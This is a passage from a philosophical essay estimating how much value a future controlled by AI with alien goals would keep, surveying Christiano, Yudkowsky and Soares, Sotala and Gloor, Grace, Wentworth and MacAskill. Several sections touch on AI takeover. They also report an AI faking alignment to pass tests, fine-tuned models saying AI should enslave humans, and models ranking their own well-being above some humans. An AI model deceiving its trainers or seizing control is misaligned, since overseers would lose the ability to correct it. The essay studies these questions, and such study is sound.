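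Barnett compared unaligned AI with ordinary generational change. We don't know what the next generation of humans will value, yet few people find it far-fetched that utilitarian aims might do as well under them as under us. Barnett considers the objection that moral values are innate a bold claim with little evidence. Utilitarianism also hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, which weakens the objection that human values have changed slowly through history.

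Shah accepted part of this. He would think it bad if future people came to glorify war and slavery and could impose those values on the universe. But he expects his values to be closer to those of future humans than to those of an unaligned AI, because he shares much more background with future humans. He also thinks people may soon be able to shape their culture more deliberately. In his model, each generation copies most of the previous generation's values and draws a few afresh. The model leaves open how far an AI would do the same, which is an empirical question.

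Shah's thousandfold difference also matters only if by-products have little value. We can use his weights in the earlier formula as the shares spent on the best use, 0.001 for humans and 0.000001 for AI systems. The alien-run future is then worth 99% as much as the human-run one if everything else has a density of 0.1, but only 0.1% as much if that density is zero.

### Workers that suffer

Everything else can also have negative value. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe how an AI could create enormous suffering without wanting any. An AI with a large project would probably build other agents to work on it, such as robots or programs that solve particular problems. Pain guides behaviour in a wide range of animals, and since evolution arrived at it, it may be the simplest way to do this. If it were also the most efficient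 way to control workers, an indifferent AI would use it. Empathy restrains humans to some extent, but it evolved among creatures who had to live with one another, and an AI with no rivals might have no use for it.

The same AI might leave out the pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Fear and disgust prompt specific responses, such as running away. Joy prompts play and exploration, which build an individual's skills, strength and friendships over time. An AI running a command economy would want its workers to respond correctly to problems, but it might not want them to acquire resources of their own. The result could be a world full of fear and disgust with hardly any joy.

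This depends on a speculative theory about human emotions, and a worker's skills would often be useful to its owner. A thought experiment gives a more general reason to expect a mixture of pleasure and pain. One writer imagines a robot that always brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of rubbish, and asks how to reward it. One unit of pleasure per piece would work, but the robot would get the first ten units however badly it did, so they are wasted. Subtracting 11 from each reward gives −1, 0 or 2 units, where a negative number means pain. The differences between the outcomes, which motivate the robot, stay the same. But if the three outcomes are equally common, its average pleasure falls from about 11.3 units to 0.3. Subtracting 12 instead makes the average −0.7.

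If pleasure and pain take resources to produce, an efficient employer would keep its workers' average welfare close to zero and wouldn't care whether it was positive or negative. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* treats it as an open question whether minds could be motivated entirely by differences between more and less pleasant states, or "gradients of bliss". It doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build minds that way even if they could.

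The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were slightly optimistic about the welfare of digital minds in their first decade. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, while 20% expected suffering to predominate. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. More importantly, the question covered only that first decade, and some of the reasons for optimism wouldn't apply to an automated PepsiCo. Nobody there would design minds to be happy for their own sake, and no customers would prefer a cheerful assistant. Other reasons might still apply. For example, happy minds could be more productive, or training could make success at a task feel good. Some of the experts' worries, such as cruelty by users, wouldn't apply without humans, but painful training and endless monotonous work could remain.

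An impartial realist has to count this suffering, because it would be arbitrary to count an AI's pleasure but ignore its pain. So impartiality can lower the realist's estimate of how good a future run by AI with alien goals would be, as well as raise it.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish a net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, from a pan-generational one, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. Retained value concerns the whole future, so the pan-generational version is closer to what we need. But counting lives ignores how good or bad each life is. If three quarters of all minds have a welfare of 1 and the rest have a welfare of −10, most lives are happy, yet the average is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75. Anyone who adds up welfare should consider this future worse than extinction. Whether happiness and suffering can be added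 on a single scale is a separate question.

The density argument applies to suffering too. Workers built for profit would suffer far less per unit of resources than minds built for torment, so the automated PepsiCo would probably score only slightly below zero. Suppose it scores −0.0001. On a linear view, with 20 billion galaxies in reach, this is as bad as two million galaxies of optimised happiness would be good. A realist who accepted that score should prefer extinction to this future, and also to a gamble with a 99.995% chance of this future and a 0.005% chance of the best feasible one.

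The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this kind of suffering incidental, because it results from pursuing some other large-scale goal, and distinguishes it from suffering that powerful agents inflict on purpose. An AI that aimed at happiness could also cause incidental suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A utilitarian AI that took this literally might launch probes run by suffering minds because designing ones that don't suffer would take too long.

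### The price of pleasure and pain

Shulman's essay asks whether pleasure and pain are equally cheap to produce. He compared hedonium with its opposite, "dolorium", which is computing hardware that yields as much pain as possible for the energy it uses. Let H be the units of pleasure per joule from hedonium, and D the units of pain per joule from dolorium. If h and u are the amounts of energy that a civilisation spends on each, then a hedonist can estimate the net value of its future as

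hH − uD

Shulman's default assumption was that H = D, meaning that hedonium produces as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium produces pain. In animals the worst pains may be stronger than the best pleasures, but he explained this by evolution: a fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it. That explanation doesn't apply to hardware designed for maximum pleasure. If he is right, even weak benevolence is enough to make the future good, since hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. A civilisation that used 1% of its energy on hedonium and 0.1% on dolorium, perhaps to carry out threats, would produce ten times as much pleasure as pain. It would break even only if the same amount of energy could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure.

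One of Shulman's readers doubted the symmetry because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and because severe pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to injury, and that artificial minds needn't have that connection.

Knutsson (2017) objected that the question may have no answer until someone defines a unit of pleasure or pain. He compared it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient when nobody has defined a unit of either. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a subject can notice, but a machine might produce an enormous number of those without suffering in any way we would recognise as severe. He also pointed out that H and D leave out what it takes to design and build the hardware. Dolorium might be easier to make than hedonium even if the two run equally well. The objection about units seems right,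 and it applies equally to the value density in the earlier model, which assumes we can compare a worker's mild contentment with the best possible experience.

Some people reject the symmetry on other grounds. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers a view on which we are motivated mainly by needs that bother us, and no state is better than perfect contentment. On that view, hedonium could at most leave a mind untroubled, and no amount of it would be a positive counterpart to agony.

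For the automated PepsiCo, both h and u are zero unless it has some use for extreme pleasure or pain. One of Shulman's readers thought the two amounts might rise and fall together. If powerful groups want to create happiness, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering. Nobody has a reason to make such threats if nobody cares about happiness or suffering. An indifferent AI with no rivals would then produce neither the greatest happiness nor the worst suffering possible, and whether its future was good or bad overall would depend on how its workers happened to feel.

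## A future handed to an evolved alien civilisation

Christiano used the automated PepsiCo to warn against welcoming whatever AI systems choose to do. But he also thought that some AI systems with aims of their own would make good heirs to the universe, such as a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer.

### Which AIs are good successors?

In 2018, Christiano described two ways a universe full of successful AI systems could be good. The systems might be aligned with humans, so that their success is also ours, or they might flourish on their own terms and we might be right to be happy for them. He worked mostly on the first possibility but considered the second a plausible plan B. His best guess was that "Which AIs are good successors?" is the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

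He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. A good successor's future must therefore be worth at least nine tenths as much as an aligned AI's. If the aligned AI's future had a retained value of 0.5, the successor's would need at least 0.45, which could still be well short of the best feasible future.

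Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would expect unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms to recover 25% of the expected value we lose by building it, though more thought could move this figure down to 0% or above 90%. If we read the 25% as an average over unaligned systems, a typical one falls far below his standard.

Christiano also distinguished being a moral patient from having good preferences. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but still want something that would ruin the galaxies. He worried that compassionate people would confuse the two, especially once developers could optimise an AI to seem sympathetic.

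### The interstellar shuffle

In the thought experiment, we simulate the Earth and wait, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We then show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and would soon overtake us. They could also align their own AI more easily, since it wouldn't think much faster than they do.

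Christiano chose this example because he wanted an unaligned AI whose origins were as similar to ours as possible. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He said he would be hesitant about the people of Earth mistreating the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would object to one country mistreating another. If every young civilisation faces a 10% risk of extinction from its own AI, and each instead hands its planet to a civilisation it has simulated, they all trade places and avoid the risk.

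The obvious problem is that selfish civilisations would keep their own planets and also receive those of other civilisations. Christiano proposed testing the simulated aliens and releasing them only if they would do the same in our position. They would have to be selective too, because, as one reader pointed out, handing control to aliens who would pass it on to anyone is as bad as handing it to a random civilisation.

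We couldn't simulate the aliens' history up to their decision, because by then they would be running large simulations of their own. Christiano thought we could instead predict the decision by simulating individuals and small groups facing similar choices. He thought that for humans, this might never require a population above 100,000. His reader replied that we understand alien societies so poorly that predicting their choices might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

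Christiano argues that even someone who cares only about the effects of their own actions has a reason to take part. We can't easily tell whether we are outside a simulation, deciding the fate of the aliens in it, or inside one ourselves, where someone is testing how kind we are. If we are inside, passing the test gets us out.

Another reader proposed dividing good successors into directly good and indirectly good ones. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good one is worth handing control to because our policy of doing so makes it more likely that someone far away gives control to beings who share our values. Christiano accepted the division and leaned weakly towards caring more about the indirect kind.

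Only direct goodness counts towards the retained value of the aliens' own future. Aliens who trade fairly could still fill our galaxies with things that are worthless on every theory of the good. Others might create great value here but never reciprocate elsewhere, and an impartial realist should welcome them even though a trader should not.

The procedure itself could also do great harm. If simulated animals can feel, each restart could repeat hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease. A hedonist would have to subtract that suffering from the value of whatever the winning civilisation achieves.

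Christiano preferred an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because an aligned AI would let us keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. A partial handover might lose less than a complete one. An essay in Forethought's newsletter suggests a deal in which present values govern the region of space around us while AI systems use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. If value scales linearly with resources, reserving one galaxy out of 20 billion would sacrifice almost none of it.

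### Is a good successor simply an aligned one?

One of Christiano's readers objected that we would hand over the universe to aliens only because we hoped they would turn out more or less friendly. If so, an AI that nobody designed to be aligned is morally valuable if and only if it turns out to be aligned anyway.

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. The simulated aliens aren't trying to do what we want, so they count as unaligned even if we love the result. When another reader pointed this out, the objector agreed that it cleared up the confusion, but still thought that an AI's moral worth depends on what it actually does.

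This objection also shows that "alien" is ambiguous. A species from another planet could have unrecognisable bodies and music but still love its young and want to understand the stars. Such a species wouldn't have alien goals in the strict sense, because humans share those final aims. Another reader suggested asking whether you could imagine sharing the successor's goals if only inessential facts about you were different. Someone who would have loved the aliens' music if she had grown up with their ears can say yes. The reader admitted having no good answer about which facts are essential.

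A realist doesn't need to pass this test, since enjoyment of the music is good whether or not we could have shared it. But the more the aliens' goals resemble ours, the less we can learn from their success about minds with really alien goals.

### What success looks like to Yudkowsky

Christiano's evolved civilisation resembles the strange but flourishing galaxy that Yudkowsky welcomed in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the point in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They would consider a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans dystopian, and they think humanity should build superintelligent AI someday.

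Yudkowsky and an impartial realist can agree about the value of a future handed to a flourishing alien civilisation. Suppose both assign it a retained value of 0.8 and assign 0 to the alternatives. If the realist thinks an AI with alien goals has a 50% chance of producing such a civilisation, the realist's expected retained value is 0.4. If Yudkowsky thinks the chance is one in a thousand, his is 0.0008. These estimates differ by a factor of 500 only because the two assign different probabilities.

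Soares argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that concern for all kinds of minds is itself a particular value, which an AI won't have by default. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky describe "a cosmic paradox of tolerance". Most possible minds don't care about variety, and one that gained power first could use its lead to stop any other civilisation from existing nearby. A diverse society might someday have room for a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, as long as none of them has absolute power.

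One of Christiano's readers argued that if valuable aliens would eventually arise in our part of the universe, a worthless AI that expands and crowds them out is much worse than a nuclear war that kills all humans, because the war would leave the galaxies free for them. On a scale where human extinction is 0, this AI would score below 0 even if it never created suffering.

### What evolution might supply

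Evolved aliens would probably share some traits with us because they would have faced similar problems. No individual could invent a technological civilisation alone, so they would need ways to cooperate and pass on knowledge. If their young had to learn a lot, they might play, as many young mammals and some birds do. They would also have evolved ways of noticing damage and opportunity, which in animals seem to involve pain and pleasure. A designed optimiser could receive its knowledge as a file and cooperate with exact copies of itself, so it might not need friendship or play.

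This is guesswork based on one planet, and a social species can still have terrible values. In Yudkowsky's 2009 story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet an evolved, spacefaring species that cares about cooperation and altruism but eats most of its own conscious children and regards this as the core of morality. An objective-list theorist might admire the species' science and loyalty. A hedonist would also count the suffering of the eaten children, who outnumber the survivors, and might judge the civilisation's overall value to be negative.

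In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether AI systems would be even slightly kind. Christiano argued that humans care a little about weaker creatures getting what they want, and that we can't be confident an AI would lack any such concern. Soares doubted that humans value this for its own sake. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into beings that understand friendship. Christiano answered that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, those people would try a different kind of help.

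One participant summarised Yudkowsky's view, using the participant's own numbers, as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and systems built by machine learning about 0%. The argument is that human kindness had many accidental causes, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Aliens might share some of these causes, while a trained network might share none. The participant found the argument unconvincing because it assumes kindness is so odd that few other processes would produce it.

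Such kindness could save humanity without making the future very good. Christiano mentions beings that might let a weaker species keep a trillionth of the universe's resources. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or at least two billion stars if the galaxy is the size of ours. That would be enormous for eight billion people, but on a linear view it preserves at most an extra trillionth of the future's value. An AI with faint traces of human preferences might also have some of the cruel ones. Another commenter asked why it wouldn't also enjoy watching its enemies suffer.

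### Aliens and mimics

For a hedonist, the value of this future depends heavily on whether the aliens feel anything. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024) that we have better grounds for thinking that aliens feel something than that many machines do.

Their argument about aliens follows the Copernican principle in astronomy, that we should not assume we occupy a special position. If many species across the universe have evolved complex societies and technology, humans would be extraordinarily lucky to be the only conscious ones. Without evidence of such luck, we should assume that behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious too.

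This default doesn't extend to machines that people build to imitate the outward signs of human consciousness. A doll that cries when you tip it over gives you no evidence of distress, because its maker added the crying to affect the person holding it. Language models learn to imitate human writing, which is full of talk about feelings. This explains why a model talks about its feelings without our having to suppose that it has any. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we shouldn't apply the same behavioural tests to aliens and robots. Their argument shows only that these signs are poor evidence of consciousness in the robots, which could still be conscious.

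The mimicry argument is also weaker against evidence from inside a model. Nobody trained Claude to have the workspace-like structure that Gurnee and colleagues found, and users never see it, so imitation of outward signs doesn't explain it as easily.

Christiano's aliens evolve in a simulation, and nobody shapes them to impress a human audience, so they aren't mimics. But they are software. If consciousness requires living cells, as Seth argues, the simulated aliens feel nothing, while a biological species with the same history would have feelings. A hedonist who doubts that software can feel should therefore place less value on handing them the future, just as Barnett's opponent discounted the paperclip makers.

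### Values learned from examples

AI systems trained on human writing didn't evolve, but their values may be closer to ours than a randomly chosen optimiser's would be. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that people expect little of value from unaligned AI because they picture a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximiser.

In 2019 the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether learned values need to be exactly right. Writers who illustrate the fragility of value usually imagine someone listing values and leaving out boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different mistakes, and its imperfect model of a face usually still looks very much like a face. She guessed that learned values would likewise be slightly off, but not in a way that destroys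 nearly everything of value.

She also doubted that an AI's first values would be final. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, as laws and social pressure already restrain corporations and other agents whose aims differ from the public's. The outcome would then depend on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence. Even if the values eventually became permanent, we might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

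John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "slightly off" has no meaning until we say how to measure distance. Two descriptions of a good future can seem close to us and be far apart in the way an AI represents the world. In a later exchange he offered a toy model. Let the best world have value 1, and let δᵢ be the amount by which an actual world differs from it in feature i. Near the best world, value is approximately

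V ≈ 1 − ½ Σ λᵢδᵢ²

where λᵢ measures how sharply value falls as feature i changes. If δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the loss is only 0.00005. If λ is 100, the same change costs 0.5, or half of all value. Value is fragile in some directions and robust in others, so we need to know which mistakes training tends to produce.

Rohin Shah was more optimistic, because machine learning is good at discovering which things are similar. Wentworth objected that a model could learn concepts that predict its data well but differ from ours, and that we have no reliable way to check. They eventually realised that Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee. We would want a guarantee before handing over the universe, but to estimate how much such a future would be worth on average, it seems right to ask what would probably happen, as Shah did.

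The most worrying reply to Grace is that an AI's learned values may fail when it searches for whatever they rate highest. One commenter suggested finding the image that a classifier rates as most like a cat and checking whether it looks like a cat. When researchers optimise images to activate parts of a network, they tend to get noise and strange repeating patterns. A network can therefore recognise ordinary examples very well and still respond most strongly to something no human would recognise. Grace's analogy works well for an AI that tries to produce a typical good future, but less well for one that searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score.

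Soares imagines where that search might lead in a parable he reprinted in the 2025 supplement. A system that began by predicting text fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The shows are complex, and no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, but there is no audience and the AI feels nothing. A hedonist would assign this future no value, even though the puppets owe a good deal to human culture.

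Other replies questioned whether training would keep an AI's values close to ours. An AI that only pretends to share its trainers' goals can pass every test regardless of its real goals, so training would no longer push those goals towards the intended ones. Another commenter worried that humans don't know their own values well enough to teach them, especially for situations nobody has faced.

### The values that models express

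Researchers have since begun to measure the values of language models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and some random variation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a single set of utilities predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent. Larger models were more coherent, and their utilities also tended to resemble one another more closely.

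Some of these preferences were disturbing. The researchers compared different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Some models also valued their own well-being above that of some humans.

These results call for caution, because a model that must choose between two options can't rate the lives as equally valuable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' expressed preferences can change a great deal when researchers present the questions differently.

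Even if the ten-to-one ratio is real, its effect on the long-term future could be small. It badly violates impartiality, and it would be dreadful in an AI that allocated medicine. But by a hedonist's standards, an AI that filled the galaxies with happy people of its favourite nationality would lose almost nothing, while one that cared equally about every nation could lose everything if it didn't care whether anyone was conscious. In Wentworth's terms, the measured error is large, but it may lie in a direction where λ is small.

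*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, studied the values Claude expresses in ordinary use rather than in forced choices. The researchers collected 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025, kept the roughly 308,000 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements, and used Claude itself to identify the values in its responses. They found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, each appearing in about 23% of the conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted those values in 3%.

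This list is reassuring, and nothing on it resembles an alien goal such as maximising paperclips. But the study recorded the considerations that appeared in Claude's answers, which could come from a final aim, a habit or the role of an assistant. Professionalism, for example, is a good quality in an assistant, but it is little evidence of what the same system would do if it controlled a galaxy and had no one to assist.

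Learned values can also change abruptly. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. When the examples included a harmless reason for the request, such as a class on computer security, the model didn't give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

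The result counts against Grace's hope that small errors in training stay small. But it fits her view that such systems learn their values from human examples, since the altered model resembled a villain from human fiction more than a system maximising something strange. This offers the impartial realist little reassurance, because a system that has learned cruelty from us might create suffering on purpose.

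## A happy human-run future judged by the same standard

So far, we have compared each alien-run future with the best feasible future. We should judge a pleasant human-run future the same way, because a low score for the paperclip makers matters less if humans would score hardly any better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a future, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and join whichever of many cultures suits them. Science advances without endangering anyone, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

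Many people would say that the future could hardly get better than common-sense utopia. If what matters is that people live as they wish, then wealth and freedom are nearly enough. Someone with this view might give that future a retained value of 0.8.

### Why a linear view gives it almost nothing

On a linear view, the main trouble with common-sense utopia is that it occupies only one solar system, while Moorhouse and MacAskill count roughly 10²² stars within reach of a civilisation from Earth. Even if its people made the best possible use of everything around the Sun, their future would have a retained value of about 10⁻²². An ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would still have a retained value of only one in 20 billion, because it would leave the other reachable galaxies unused.

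On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On this view, the gamble is nearly 100,000 trillion times as valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this looks fanatical.

Spreading the same way of life across the galaxies might not raise the score much. On a linear view, the best future consists of as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If almost everything else yields far less value, 20 billion galaxies of free and happy people could also score close to 0.

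Their evidence for such a large gap comes partly from reports of extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men exaggerated. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide spread, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a million.

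Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by MacAskill and Assadi, is more skeptical. It tests the claim that other likely uses of resources with positive value yield, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the best uses. One reason for doubt is that sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. Another comes from a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years is implying that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best of their own.

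Our preferences may be a poor guide here, since evolution didn't shape us for bliss and we can't imagine what other minds might feel. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic even assuming hedonism is true, and they find the question harder still on other theories. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think uncertainty is enough to support their argument, because even a modest chance of an enormous gap makes the expected gap large. But the size of the expected gap depends on the unit, as it did when we compared the paperclip makers' experience with ours. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as a typical one, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. If a typical use is worth 1, the best use is worth 109 on average, so a typical use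 looks less than 1% as good. If the best use is worth 1, a typical use is worth 0.09 on average, so it looks 9% as good.

MacAskill and Assadi raise a related worry about letting the largest gaps dominate. A gap of a hundred thousand, or of ten billion, is also possible, and we have no good reason to think each larger gap is a hundred times less likely than the last. The expected value of the best use might then have no finite limit. Unused galaxies therefore give much stronger support to the linear view's harsh assessment of common-sense utopia than undiscovered kinds of bliss do.

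### Views on which value has a limit

One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value is bounded, meaning that no future can have more than some fixed amount of value. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify views by asking how likely a mostly great future would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view "fussy" if that probability is very low, say under 1%, and "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would count as mostly great. Linear views are fussy because they count a future as mostly great only if it uses most of the reachable resources in nearly the best way.

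A bound on the value of the whole universe changes less than one might expect. Let W be the value of everything outside our civilisation's control, x the value that our civilisation adds, and f a rising curve that flattens towards the bound. Our contribution is then

f(W + x) − f(W) ≈ f′(W) × x

where f′(W) is the slope of the curve at W. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, x is tiny beside W, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. Doubling x then nearly doubles our contribution, so the view is as fussy as a linear one.

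A bound on the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere, works differently. If the bound is low, common-sense utopia can come close to it. Such a view still needs a rule for combining good and bad things. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad. One unit of good is the amount in common-sense utopia, and one unit of bad would cancel it. For illustration, let

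f(x) = 4x / (4x + 1)

so that one unit of good scores 0.8 and an enormous amount scores almost 1. If we count the bad separately, the value of the future is f(g) − b. If we combine the two before applying the bound, the value is f(g − b) when the good outweighs the bad, and g − b otherwise.

Neither formula limits how bad things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a limit implausible, since a view that counts the bad separately from the good could then imply that we should add any amount of misery to an already hellish world for the sake of a little happiness.

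An AI civilisation that uses all 10²² star systems a millionth as well as possible would produce 10¹⁶ units of good. It might contain no suffering, or it might contain 10¹² units of bad, one for every 10,000 units of good. A civilisation of wretched workers might instead contain 10¹² units of good and 10¹⁶ units of bad.

| Future | Linear, or bounded over the whole universe | Bounded contribution, bad counted separately | Bounded contribution, good and bad combined |
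|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia, with no suffering | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI civilisation with no suffering | 0.000001 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| AI civilisation with a little suffering | 0.000001 | About −10¹² | Almost 1 |
| AI civilisation with mostly suffering | −0.000001 | About −10¹⁶ | About −10¹⁶ |

On a linear view, the AI civilisation without suffering is worth ten thousand trillion times as much as common-sense utopia, even though it wastes nearly everything. A realist with this view should prefer an automated company of faintly contented workers to a hundred billion wonderfully happy people near Earth. Humans could settle the galaxies too, and their future would then probably be worth much more. But someone who finds the comparison absurd has a reason, independent of AI, to doubt the linear view.

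Counting bad things separately from good ones makes a view fussy for another reason. A civilisation could fill every reachable star system with good things, but if one part in 10²² went bad, its value could fall from almost 1 to about 0. The same proportion of the world's wealth today is about four millionths of a cent. A small future has an advantage here because less can go wrong in it. An alien-run future would have to be almost perfectly free of suffering to score well, and agents indifferent to suffering have no reason to make it so.

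Only the view in the last column is easygoing. On that view, an alien-run future would keep nearly all the value possible as long as its happiness clearly outweighed its suffering, which is the conclusion the realist needed for the original objection.

But this view has serious problems. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled the happiness elsewhere, a future would score 0, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the score to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could turn a future no better than extinction into a wonderful one. The view can also make extinction preferable, because no future scores above 1 while some score −10¹⁶. A realist who relied on it to welcome an alien-run future would have to be almost certain that the workers wouldn't be unhappy on balance, because extinction would be better if the chance of the bottom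 row were above one in 10¹⁶.

An impartial realist also has trouble justifying an upper limit on the value humanity can add, because no civilisation's contribution is special from what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". The realist could treat every civilisation alike by limiting the value of each isolated region of space and adding up the regions. But a person's joy would then count for less in a crowded region, which is as hard to accept as it was for copies of bliss.

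### Objections to the classification

The claim that a bound over the whole universe makes little practical difference depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), where k sets how quickly value approaches the bound. Our contribution is then

f(W + x) − f(W) = e^(−W/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k))

The factor containing W multiplies the value of every future equally, so it cancels out of retained value. If k is one unit, common-sense utopia has a retained value of about 0.63 however many other civilisations exist. So at least one view of this type is much easier to satisfy than a linear one.

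Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that on such a curve a crowded universe would be so close to the bound that nothing we did would matter much. A defender of the curve who wants our future to matter has to choose a much larger k, which makes the curve almost straight over the range we can affect. This seems a good reply to someone who thinks the long-term future is hugely important, but it doesn't refute someone who accepts that the stakes are low.

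Even on a linear view, extra resources may have diminishing value. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a utilitarian who hopes to produce infinite value, or to bargain with other civilisations or with beings who are simulating us. This utilitarian would try the most promising methods and partners first, so extra galaxies would be worth less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the target would still be narrow, because only a very unusual future would pursue these aims at all.

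People can also hit a narrow target by aiming at it. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no arrangements of matter make a working car, yet factories reliably build working cars. The classification describes futures in which hardly anyone is trying to bring about the best outcome. It leaves open whether humans or AI systems would try, though agents with wholly alien goals would not try to bring it about.

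### The share and the ratio

On a fussy view, an alien-run future and a happy human-run future may both achieve very little of the best feasible value. A realist should therefore report the alien-run future's value both as a fraction of the best feasible value and as a fraction of the human-run future's value.

Suppose the alien-run future has a retained value of 0.01 and the human-run future 0.02. Yudkowsky is then right that the AI would lose almost everything, 99% of the possible value, but humans would lose 98%. The alien-run future is half as good as the human-run one, so getting it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the human-run future and extinction. The difference of 0.01 is a small share of the possible value, but on a linear view it equals the value of 200 million galaxies used in the best way.

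Neither figure can replace the other. If the two futures scored 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio would still be a half, but the loss from an AI takeover would be 40 times as large. If they scored 0.0001 and 0.02, the loss would be nearly the whole value of the human-run future.

The choice of figures can change what we should do. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. To adapt their example to AI, suppose a treaty would cut the chance of an alien-run future from 20% to 10%, but would reduce the value of the human-run future by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.018.

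| Value of the alien-run future | Expected value without the treaty | Expected value with the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0160 | 0.0162 |
| 0.01 | 0.0180 | 0.0172 |

The treaty is slightly better than no treaty if the alien-run future is worth nothing, but it does harm if that future is worth half as much as the human-run one. Someone who rounded 0.01 down to 0 because it is "almost nothing" would make the wrong choice.

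### Guesses at the ratio

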